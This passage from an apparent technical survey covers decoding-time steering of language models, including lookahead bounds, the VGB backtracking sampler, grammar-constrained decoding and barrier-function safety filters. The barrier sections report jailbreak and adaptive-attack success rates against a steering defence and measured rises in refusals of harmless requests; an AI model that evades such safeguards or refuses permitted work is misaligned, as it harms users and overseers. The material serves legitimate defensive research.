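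*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) gives a more general bound with the same denominator, 1 − γ^N. It also defines the controller by its first action, so the same example applies. The bound has another term for errors in the model, which is zero for text, and one for an optimiser that misses the best plan.

Text generation normally uses no discount, because a good ending is worth just as much after 500 tokens as after 50. With γ = 1, the factor γ^N is also 1, so looking further ahead no longer reduces the effect of an error at the end of the window. The only gain is that the window reaches the end of the text sooner, so 20 tokens of lookahead improve the bound only from 998ε to 960ε.

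*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that a few steps of lookahead correct most of the error in an imperfect terminal cost. It relies on Bertsekas's result that planning ahead and applying the first action amounts to one step of Newton's method for finding the optimal cost. Near the solution, each Newton step roughly squares the error. In the toy system with the doubling state, for example, a terminal cost 17% too high gave a closed-loop cost within half a percent of the optimum. But that system has smooth costs and continuous actions. When a decoder takes the single best token, a small error either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to a different token.

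Lookahead may still work better than the worst case implies. In one experiment in *Plan Online, Learn Offline*, a simulated humanoid had to get up from the floor with no rewards inside the window, only a learned value 64 steps ahead, much like a text decoder. It rose consistently, whereas greedy use of the same value function did not work well. The comparison is imperfect, however, because a humanoid can usually recover from a bad move.

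A decoder that samples its tokens and pays a KL penalty does get something like the Newton effect. Suppose W is within ε of the exact soft value, and the decoder uses the one-token sampling rule. Its next-token distribution is then the ideal one multiplied by exp(δ/β), where δ is the error of W for each token. By Hoeffding's lemma, the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ε²/(2β²). Adding this up over the response and multiplying by β gives

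shortfall from the optimum ≤ T · ε² / (2β).

With T = 500, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.25, compared with 9.98 for the greedy decoder. The shortfall can still grow in proportion to length.

### Three letters and a late critic

Small errors can also add up without lowering the reward. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example with three letters, a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no c. The ideal decoder therefore writes random strings of a and b. Suppose the value estimate is correct, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last letter is a.

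With ε = 0.1, the decoder picks a 52.4% of the time and b 47.6%. Hardly anyone would notice this in a text of 20 letters. In 500 letters, the expected number of a's is 262, while the ideal decoder averages 250 with a standard deviation of about 11. The bias grows in proportion to the length T and the natural variation grows with √T, so the ratio of bias to variation grows like ε√T. The total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two decoders give to any set of texts, is about 0.08 for 20 letters and 0.40 for 500.

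All of these texts still pass the test. The decoder only gets their proportions wrong, which matters if a user wants varied or unbiased output but not if any valid answer will do.

In the other example, the decoder does lose reward. The response is a string of zeros and ones, the base model picks each with equal probability, and the reward is the share of ones. With β = 1/T, the ideal decoder writes a one 73% of the time. Suppose the value estimate for a prefix always ignores its last token. Both candidates for the next token then get the same score, so the decoder copies the base model. Its expected reward is 0.5 instead of 0.73, even though the estimated value of exp(reward/β) is always within a factor of two of the correct value.

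Lookahead solves this problem completely. With N = 2 and m = 1, the decoder looks two tokens ahead but commits only the first, whose quality is reflected in the score after two tokens. With N = m = 2, it would also commit the second token of each pair, without information about its quality. Making fewer decisions is therefore not always better. When mistakes affect the score late, it helps to look past the tokens being committed.

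Rohatgi and colleagues also show that errors do not build up when the value estimate is consistent, meaning that it is the exact value for some other reward. A decoder guided by such an estimate samples exactly from the ideal distribution for that other reward. If exp(reward/β) differs between the original reward and the other one by at most a factor of 1 + ε on every finished text, the probability of any text is off by at most a factor of (1 + ε)², whatever its length.

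The estimate in the three-letter example isn't consistent. If a consistent estimate made the decoder favour a to the same degree at every letter, it would have to overrate the all-a text of 500 letters by a factor of more than ten billion, which the accuracy assumption rules out. Ordinary regression doesn't enforce consistency. Some methods compute the value from a second language model's probabilities, which makes it consistent automatically, though it may be harder to learn. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why such implicit values seem to guide the choice of individual tokens better than explicitly trained ones.

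### VGB: steering with a delete key

The late critic's score still shows that the previous token was bad. VGB, the sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, uses this information by sometimes deleting the last token. VGB generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum introduced in 1989 for sampling combinatorial objects.

Let U(s) be the decoder's estimate of the base model's expected exp(reward/β) from prefix s. For a pass/fail task, U(s) can instead be the estimated probability of passing. VGB then works as follows:

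1. Start with an empty response.
2. Give each possible next token v the weight π_ref(v | s) · U(sv), as in ordinary steering. Give "delete the last token" the weight U(s). If the response is finished, deletion is the only move.
3. Do nothing with probability one half, a pause that the proof needs. Otherwise pick a move with probability proportional to its weight.
4. After a fixed number of moves, return the response if it is finished. If not, run the walk again.

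If U is exact, the weights of the next tokens add up to U(s), so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. If they add up to only a quarter of U(s), the walk deletes 80% of the time. With the late critic, it deletes a zero 65% of the time and a one only 41% of the time, so the late information affects the text.

The walk's long-run distribution over finished responses can still be correct when U is wrong. Moving from s to sv has the same weight as moving back, π_ref(sv) · U(sv), where π_ref(sv) is the base model's probability of the whole prefix. Because these weights match, the walk visits each text in the long run in proportion to the total weight of the moves connected to it. A finished response y has only one such move, with weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) if the decoder uses the actual reward there. The walk therefore visits finished responses exactly in proportion to q\*. Errors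 at unfinished prefixes affect only how long the walk takes to reach this distribution.

The main theorem assumes that the reward on finished text is exact and that U is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value at every unfinished prefix. The walk then gets as close to q\* as desired in a number of moves proportional to T²(1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the walk is at a finished response only about 1/T of the time, the simple version needs about T³ moves, which a refinement reduces to about T². For 500 tokens, T² is 250,000, compared with 500 steps for ordinary decoding. Best-of-n sampling or rejection sampling on complete responses can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with length.

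Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that assumes only that U is accurate on average over text drawn from q\*. Most responses typical of q\* keep a reasonable share of their probability, so a user could run VGB several times and select the best response. The number of moves in this proof grows like T⁵. They also show that some natural assumptions, including a small mean squared error in the soft value, are too weak for any efficient algorithm to work. A low training loss therefore does not establish that VGB will work.

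Deletion makes tokens reversible, which removes one of the obstacles to applying MPC theory to text. A mistake then requires extra computation instead of reducing the reward, much as goods at the wrong depot require extra transport. This works only while the text is hidden from the user. The theorem also doesn't cover every dead end. If no completion of a prefix can pass, its true value is zero, and an estimate within a constant factor must be zero too. A W that stays positive after "Sure" has ruined the JSON response violates the assumption, and the walk may then spend a very long time below that token.

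In the experiments, VGB matched the target distribution better than ordinary steering, usually at a higher computational cost:

- On the three-letter task with a trained value function, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length.
- On a task in which the values at many positions are hard to learn, VGB found a passing response in less time than ordinary steering.
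- On sequences of balanced brackets, Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB with block selection, using blocks of 1 to 16 tokens and up to 32 candidates. No setting beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.
- On generating Python test cases with a small Qwen model, the error in the distribution of lengths fell from 92.2 to 69.8, with standard errors of about 7 and 8. The variety of cases was about the same.
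- On writing a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", VGB's sentences were more coherent according to GPT-4o-mini. No trained value function was needed.

The implementation stops as soon as the walk reaches a finished response, which saves time but can bias the distribution.

### Later work on backtracking

Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026), in *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, study how much backtracking a decoder needs if it can resume from any earlier state. In their basic example, each of n steps goes right with probability one half and otherwise leads to a dead end. For n = 20, a run without backtracking succeeds about once in a million attempts, but an algorithm that can retry each step needs only 40 steps on average. They prove that, given the exact expected number of steps remaining, the best algorithm never has to undo more than the latest step.

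Longer backtracking therefore helps only to correct earlier misjudgements. Azarmehr and colleagues give an efficient method for estimates whose random noise is independent at each evaluation, so that repeated evaluations average it out. But a learned scorer usually repeats the same error. They also show that no efficient algorithm can succeed when the errors are chosen adversarially, even if they are only a few percent. This doesn't contradict the VGB theorem, because their estimates are of the number of steps to a target, while VGB's are of expected reward.

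VGB can reach an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for masked diffusion models, which fill in the blanks of a text in any order. Its sampler can blank out a token anywhere and is more likely to remove one whose absence raises the estimated value. The proved number of steps again grows with the square of the length. The sampler repaired faulty bracket sequences with near-perfect accuracy, using far fewer moves than VGB. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't use this method directly.

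*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outputs such as images. Errors in the scorer again do not change the target distribution, but they slow the sampler down, and when compute is limited, scoring can use enough of it to cancel the gains.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, look for a faster alternative to deletion. They analyse sequential Monte Carlo, which works on many partial responses at once. Its parallel running time grows only in proportion to T, while VGB's moves have to happen one after another. The error in total variation is at most

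√( T² · C · (D + 1) / P ),

where P is the number of partial responses, C limits how much the ideal decoder raises the probability of any single token, and D measures the error of the value estimate. With T = 500, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes a hundred million partial responses.

They also prove that, even if every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, the minimum number of partial responses grows slowly with length unless the method uses scores from later positions. For 500 tokens, the formula for this minimum gives less than one, so as far as the theory shows, the number needed could be almost anywhere between one and a hundred million.

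On the vast majority of 500 mathematics problems, 32 partial responses did at least as well as best-of-32 sampling. But when Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply the reward model separated good from bad steps on ten problems, accuracy was often higher when the value error was larger. They suspect that sharper scores remove more wrong solutions, even if they also remove some correct ones. The guarantees for VGB and for sequential Monte Carlo concern only how closely they match q\*, which is a different goal from finding one correct answer.

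### Choosing whole blocks

Blockwise best-of-K reduces the number of decisions directly. The base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the decoder keeps the one with the highest W, and the process repeats until the text ends. Lookahead and commitment are both M tokens long.

Sampling K blocks can miss the best possible block. If W for the best sampled block is at most η below the maximum, each decision can lose up to 2ε + η. For 500 tokens in blocks of 20, the total loss is at most 48ε + 25η, where η counts for all 25 blocks because sampling can also miss the best final block. Exact search over single tokens can lose up to 998ε, so the blockwise guarantee is better as long as η is below 38ε. Whether η is that small depends on how often the base model writes good blocks. If the best block has a probability of one in a billion, no practical value of K helps much.

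Mudgal and colleagues tested this first with response length as the reward, which a decoder can't exploit. Blockwise selection with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 sampling of complete responses. Token-by-token steering with the same value model produced shorter responses at the same divergence, but still did better than three methods that retrain the language model. Blockwise selection worked well with the CD-Q value model but much less well with the noisier CD-FUDGE, as expected of a method that always takes the highest score.

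Mudgal and colleagues found that guiding decoding in blocks worked better than guiding it token by token in their helpfulness and harmlessness test. Both methods used the same value models, so better scoring of finished text cannot explain the difference. They also varied the block size up to 32 tokens, and smaller blocks generally had a lower win rate at the same KL divergence.

For blocks, that comparison uses an upper limit on the divergence, (log K − (K − 1)/K) times the number of blocks, instead of a measured value. Halving the block size doubles this limit even if the actual divergence changes less, so part of the disadvantage of small blocks could come from the formula.

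With blocks, unlike complete responses, the user can start reading after the first M tokens. Blocks also combine well with training. On a base model already fine-tuned on preferences, K = 8 gave about the same result as K = 32 on the original model.

A fixed block length can cut a sentence in the middle, where a reward model trained on complete responses is least reliable. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CARDS, a method that uses segments of varying length. CARDS ends a segment when the base model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins. It also ends any segment that reaches about 32 tokens. The reward model then scores the text so far. If the score r reaches a threshold, CARDS keeps the segment. If r is below the threshold, CARDS keeps the segment with probability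 exp((r − threshold)/β). When it rejects a segment, it generates a new one and repeats the test. The threshold rises as the response gets longer.

In their tests, scores at these boundaries predicted the score of the full response better than scores after fixed-length segments. These are the costs for responses of up to 128 tokens with LLaMA-7B:

| Method | Language-model passes per response | Reward-model passes per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
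|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| ARGS (40 candidates per token) | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN (tree search over segments) | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

CARDS took about 68% less time than best-of-20 sampling with LLaMA and about 80% less with Mistral-7B. The gain in quality was small and depended on the model. With LLaMA, GPT-4 gave CARDS responses an average score of 6.28, compared with 6.05 for TreeBoN, 5.82 for ARGS and 5.80 for best-of-20. With Mistral, all four methods scored between 7.45 and 7.65.

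### The price of candidates and rollouts

The cost changes completely when the decoder has no learned W and has to finish each candidate to score it. Suppose it compares K candidates per decision and completes each one J times. With blocks of M tokens, the candidates themselves take K · T tokens, and the completions take about

K · J · ( T²/(2M) − T/2 )

more. (For single tokens, one pass of the base model supplies all the candidates.) For T = 500, K = 10 and J = 4:

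| Method | Tokens generated | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens, learned W | 500 | 5,000 |
| Blocks of 20, learned W | 5,000 | 250 |
| Best of 10 complete responses | 5,000 | 10 |
| Blocks of 20, four completions each | 245,000 | 970 |
| Single tokens, four completions each | 4,990,000 | 19,970 |

The compute used for blocks with completions is enough for best-of-490 sampling, and the compute used for single tokens with completions is enough for best-of-9,980. Any claim that lookahead helps should therefore include a comparison with sampling that many complete responses.

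Four completions give only a rough estimate. If half of a prefix's completions pass a test, the average of J completions has a standard error of 0.5/√J, which is 0.25 for J = 4. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 completions per candidate. Even then, the average estimates the mean value, which can be far below the best-case value that the 2ε bound assumes.

A decoder that generates completions should at least keep the best one, as fortified rollout does. A decoder that uses a learned W has no completion to fall back on, so the 2ε bound favours committing to blocks, provided the base model often writes good ones and W can score a block accurately as soon as it ends. If a mistake affects W's score only after a few more tokens, the decoder can generate slightly past the end of each block, score the longer text and commit only to the block itself.

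## Keeping an acceptable completion reachable

A user whose program crashes on invalid JSON needs every response to pass a yes-or-no test, whatever its score. Bounds on lost reward don't help with this. The test could be a parser, or a threshold on a reward model's score for the finished text.

A terminal constraint keeps an acceptable completion reachable by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set. For text, the natural terminal set is the set of safe prefixes, which are prefixes that have an acceptable completion within the token limit. Decoding only appends tokens, so if a plan ends at a safe prefix, every earlier prefix in the plan is also safe. The constraint therefore permits the same next tokens for any lookahead length.

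Banning unacceptable next tokens is weaker than keeping an acceptable completion reachable. For example, a decoder that checks each word against a list of forbidden words can still start a sentence that only a forbidden word would complete.

Unlike a terminal constraint, a terminal value trades acceptability against reward and divergence. Suppose invalid text has reward −5, valid text has reward 0, β = 1, and the base model writes valid text once in a thousand attempts. The exact soft value makes invalid text about 150 times less likely relative to valid text, yet 87% of responses are still invalid. A terminal constraint reduces that share to zero. It does not rank acceptable texts, so a decoder can use the constraint to exclude tokens and a terminal value to choose among the rest.

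### Six brackets

Suppose a text must consist of exactly six properly matched brackets, and the base model samples "(" or ")" with equal probability at every step.

A local mask forbids ")" when no bracket is open. Every prefix that it permits has a valid completion of some length. But after "((((" the text needs four closing brackets and has room for only two. A mask that takes the token limit into account also forbids "(" when too few tokens would remain to close every open bracket. The two masks give these probabilities:

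| Text | Local mask | Mask with token limit | Base model, valid texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ((())) | 3.1% | 25% | 20% |
| (()()) | 3.1% | 12.5% | 20% |
| (())() | 6.3% | 12.5% | 20% |
|(()) | 6.3% | 25% | 20% |
|()() | 12.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Brackets left open | 68.8% | 0% | 0% |

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe the same failure in JSON, where a model can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens. To their knowledge, the widely used tools for structured output all apply local masks. Their alternative works for any format that can be checked by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text token by token and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. Working backward from the last position, the algorithm marks the states that can still reach an accepting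 state in the tokens left. During generation, it permits only tokens that lead to a marked state.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) requires its automaton to have a path from every reachable state to an accepting state. This rules out prefixes with no valid completion, but the path may exceed the token limit. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), some outputs repeated endlessly under the constraint, which happens more often with smaller models.

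*ChopChop* (2025) calls a constrained decoder sound if every text it produces meets the constraint, and complete if it can produce every text that meets it. In the six-bracket example, the mask with a token limit is both sound and complete, but decoding with it produces "((()))" twice as often as "(()())", even though the base model gives both strings the same probability.

### The probability of a valid future

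The mask gives the wrong probabilities because it treats all permitted tokens alike. After the opening "(", three valid texts continue with "(" and two with ")", but the mask gives each token a probability of one half.

Let Φ(s) be the probability that the base model, left to finish prefix s unaided, produces a valid text. Here Φ is 3/16 after "((" and 2/16 after "()". The exact rule samples the next token in proportion to

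π_ref(v | s) · Φ(sv),

which picks "(" 60% of the time at this point. Applying the rule at every step gives each of the five texts its 20%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general result, which probability theorists know as a Doob h-transform.

The rule is also the soft-value rule for a reward of 0 on valid text and minus infinity on invalid text. Under this reward, the soft value of a prefix s is β log Φ(s), and its best-case value is 0 if a valid completion exists and minus infinity otherwise. The best-case value reproduces the mask, so the mask also does not account for how rarely the base model would write a valid completion.

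*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harm a grammar mask can do. The paper's example grammar permits only 00000 and five-digit binary strings that start with 1. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, Mixtral, an open model, complied about 90% of the time without the mask but only 30% of the time with it. Once the model had started with 0, the mask forced it to write 00000.

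*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same grammar with a base model that picks 0 and 1 with equal probability. All 17 permitted strings should then be equally likely, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. Φ corrects this, with a value of 1/16 after an initial 0 and 1 after an initial 1.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking is exact only if Φ is the same for every permitted token. They measured the distortion with Qwen3-8B as total variation distance, which has a maximum of 1. For strings of 16 matched brackets nested at most three deep, the distance was 0.996. This is an extreme case, because the model wrote a valid string unaided only about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance was between 0.17 and 0.68.

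Computing Φ, like computing the soft value, generally means summing over all continuations. Nie and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which means that it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. This holds even if the base model ignores context. Researchers have therefore tried several approximations:

- Park and colleagues start with the mask and learn from each sample. Whenever the grammar rules out a token, their algorithm subtracts that token's probability from its estimate of Φ for the prefixes leading there. The estimates start too high and converge to the exact values.
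- Özgü and colleagues train a small model to predict Φ from the next token and the state of the parser. On one family of grammars, it brought the output up to 113 times closer to the target than masking did, measured by KL divergence.
- Nie and colleagues look one token further ahead with the grammar. On bracket strings this reduced a distance of 0.418 to 0.359, while exact values of Φ reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats the one-token estimate made the distortion worse.

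As long as the decoder keeps the mask, an error in Φ changes only how often it produces each valid text. Validity depends on the automaton, which the decoder can track exactly.

### Models that allow exact decoding

For some simpler sequence models, an algorithm can handle both validity and probability exactly. In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state changes at random from step to step and produces an observation at each one. The next state depends only on the current one, so an algorithm can merge all histories that end in the same state.

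A rule such as "state 3 may occur only after state 1" breaks this property because it depends on the past. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) restores the property by adding a controller, a small memory that records the part of the past the rule depends on. Here, one bit is enough to record whether state 1 has occurred. The controller blocks transitions that break the rule. It also imposes a terminal constraint by accepting a sequence only if the controller's final state lies in a chosen set.

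The standard algorithms for hidden Markov models then find the exact probabilities and the single best sequence. The method is also exact for other scorers that add up terms for single labels and neighbouring pairs, including neural networks with such an output layer. The rule must need only finite memory, but the amount can be large. For example, forbidding any repeated state among S states takes 2^S controller states.

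Patel and Damiano compared exact decoding with beam search on labelling the parts of fruit-fly genes, using the same neural scores and rules for both. In 600 attempts per network, beam search failed to find a valid labelling 8 times with one network and 28 times with the other, because every partial sequence it had kept led to a dead end. Exact decoding always found one. On recordings from body-worn sensors, both methods always returned valid labels, but with one of the networks, exact decoding was right 94.3% of the time and beam search 72.3%.

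Another test showed that validity depends on the rules given to the decoder. When Patel and Damiano supplied the wrong order of events, every decoded sequence obeyed those rules and none obeyed the true ones.

A language model does not fit this framework because different prefixes generally lead to different next-token probabilities, so the algorithm cannot merge them. Dang and colleagues instead train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model and combine it with the automaton. The combined calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model but approximate for the language model. They use it to propose tokens in sequential Monte Carlo, whose weights correct for the difference between the two models. The method approached the target distribution with far fewer partial responses than local masks needed.

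### Barrier functions

No automaton defines harmful text, so some researchers train a classifier to mark out an acceptable region. They then adjust the network's activations to keep them inside that region, mainly using control barrier functions.

A barrier function b gives each state h a number that is zero or positive inside the acceptable region and negative outside. It qualifies as a control barrier function if some control always satisfies

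db/dt ≥ −α · b(h),

where α is a positive constant. With α = 0.5, b may fall at a rate of at most 0.2 when it is 0.4, and at most 0.05 when it is 0.1. The state can approach the boundary but must slow down as it gets closer, so b never becomes negative. Engineers call such a region forward invariant. The controller changes the planned action only as much as the inequality requires, and it needs no lookahead.

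If the model of the dynamics is right, a control barrier function guarantees that the state stays in the region, but not that the region contains only harmless text.

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model's hidden state, the vector of numbers inside one of its layers. Its method, BarrierSteer, trains barrier functions on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses. It labels every token of an unsafe response "unsafe", even if the response begins harmlessly. When a barrier is negative during generation, BarrierSteer moves the hidden state just far enough to satisfy the inequality. It can also merge several barriers into one.

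Their theorem assumes that the barriers are smooth and that the controller can freely set how the hidden state changes from one token to the next. Under these assumptions, the region is locally forward invariant, and a state outside it moves back toward it exponentially fast. The theorem does not establish a positive margin, and the one-step approximation does not predict the hidden states of later tokens.

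The tests used requests for harmful content, disguised by nine attack methods that had also supplied training data. The requests themselves were new. A tenth, adaptive attack was optimised against the defended model and played no part in training. The arrows show the change from the undefended model to BarrierSteer:

| Model | Success of the nine attacks | Success of the adaptive attack | Refusals of harmless requests |
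|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 53.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74.0% → 19.6% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72.0% → 1.6% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62.0% → 24.8% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The defence works well against familiar attacks. But the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, so the theorem does not guarantee acceptable text.

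*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) aims for a positive margin. Its state is the set of token vectors as they pass through the layers of a transformer. Layer depth takes the place of time, so the filter does not plan over future tokens. It adjusts the first token's vector, and attention carries the effect to the last token, where a classifier scores toxicity.

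Let h now stand for the clearance, which is the toxicity threshold minus the score. An ordinary barrier filter keeps h above zero but allows it to come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues use a barrier Lyapunov function, such as log( h/(h − ε) ), which grows without limit as the clearance falls toward a chosen margin ε. The filter pushes this function down toward its value at a target clearance h_c. They prove that

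h(t) ≥ min( h(0), h_c ) > ε.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a target clearance of 0.3, a run that starts with a score of 0.2 or less keeps it there. The proof has several premises:

- The classifier is smooth, and the state avoids points where the score has no slope.
- Adjusting the first token can always influence the last one.
- The filter acts continuously, and its adjustments can be as large as necessary.
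- The run starts with a clearance above ε that is not shrinking too fast. Near the margin, it must already be growing.

The test used a transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, and ε = 0.1. Across 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% broke the margin, possibly because the simulation updated the filter in discrete steps. The larger clearance required about 56 times as much control effort.

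The main limit, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge, is that their guarantee concerns an idealised continuous-time transformer and a classifier's score. They make no claims about deployed language models.

### A safe ending as the terminal set

A barrier filter limits the current score but does not establish that an acceptable completion still exists. Appending a short, fixed ending could establish this directly. Let e be a sentence such as "I can't help further with this", followed by the end-of-sequence token. The terminal set then contains every prefix s for which s followed by e passes the test and fits within the token limit. Both conditions are easy to check, and the test always runs on a complete text.

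A decoder could use the ending as follows:

1. Check that e alone is an acceptable response to the prompt, and store it as the current plan.
2. Search for a continuation of N tokens that passes the test when followed by e. If the search succeeds, store the continuation and e as the new plan.
3. Write the first m tokens of the stored plan and search again. The decoder may finish without e if it finds a complete response that passes.
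4. If a search finds nothing, keep following the stored plan.

The stored plan always passes, so the final response does too. The argument for recursive feasibility is the same as in fortified rollout, but each candidate requires only a few extra tokens instead of a full completion.

A refusal isn't an acceptable ending for every prefix. It can't retract dangerous instructions the response has already given, and it would make any JSON object invalid. The decoder therefore has to start in the terminal set and keep a way back to it. If the user can't see the draft, the decoder can instead delete it and write only the refusal, much as VGB deletes tokens.

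This construction makes the decoder somewhat less useful. In the bleach example, "Yes. I can't help further with this" would tell the user that mixing bleach and vinegar is fine, so a decoder with N = 1 could never open with "Yes". With a longer lookahead, the decoder could reach the warning about chlorine gas, after which the ending is harmless. As in ordinary MPC, a longer lookahead makes more starting points usable.

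Failed searches can also make a decoder refuse harmless requests. If a decoder writes 25 blocks, commits to each block in full, and fails to find an acceptable next block 2% of the time, about 40% of its responses will end in a refusal, even if every request is harmless. A stricter test makes such failures more common. Tran and colleagues measured a related trade-off by increasing BarrierSteer's steering strength on Qwen2-1.5B a hundredfold. The adaptive attack's success rate fell from 24.8% to 2.7%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29.4% to 76.9%, and accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

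*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) gives a closely related construction for structured output. The algorithm computes the smallest number of tokens needed to finish validly from each state of the automaton, and permits a token only if a valid ending would still fit within the token limit. Asadulaev proves that every output is then valid under any limit that allows a valid output at all, and that no less restrictive rule achieves this. Under tight limits, all 90 test outputs were valid, compared with 3 of 90 without the rule. The rule checks only the format, so a valid output may still contain wrong values.

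Checking whether a response is a refusal requires a judge of content in place of the automaton. If that judge is a learned model, the construction guarantees only that the judge accepts the response, and a wider search is more likely to find a response that the judge wrongly accepts.
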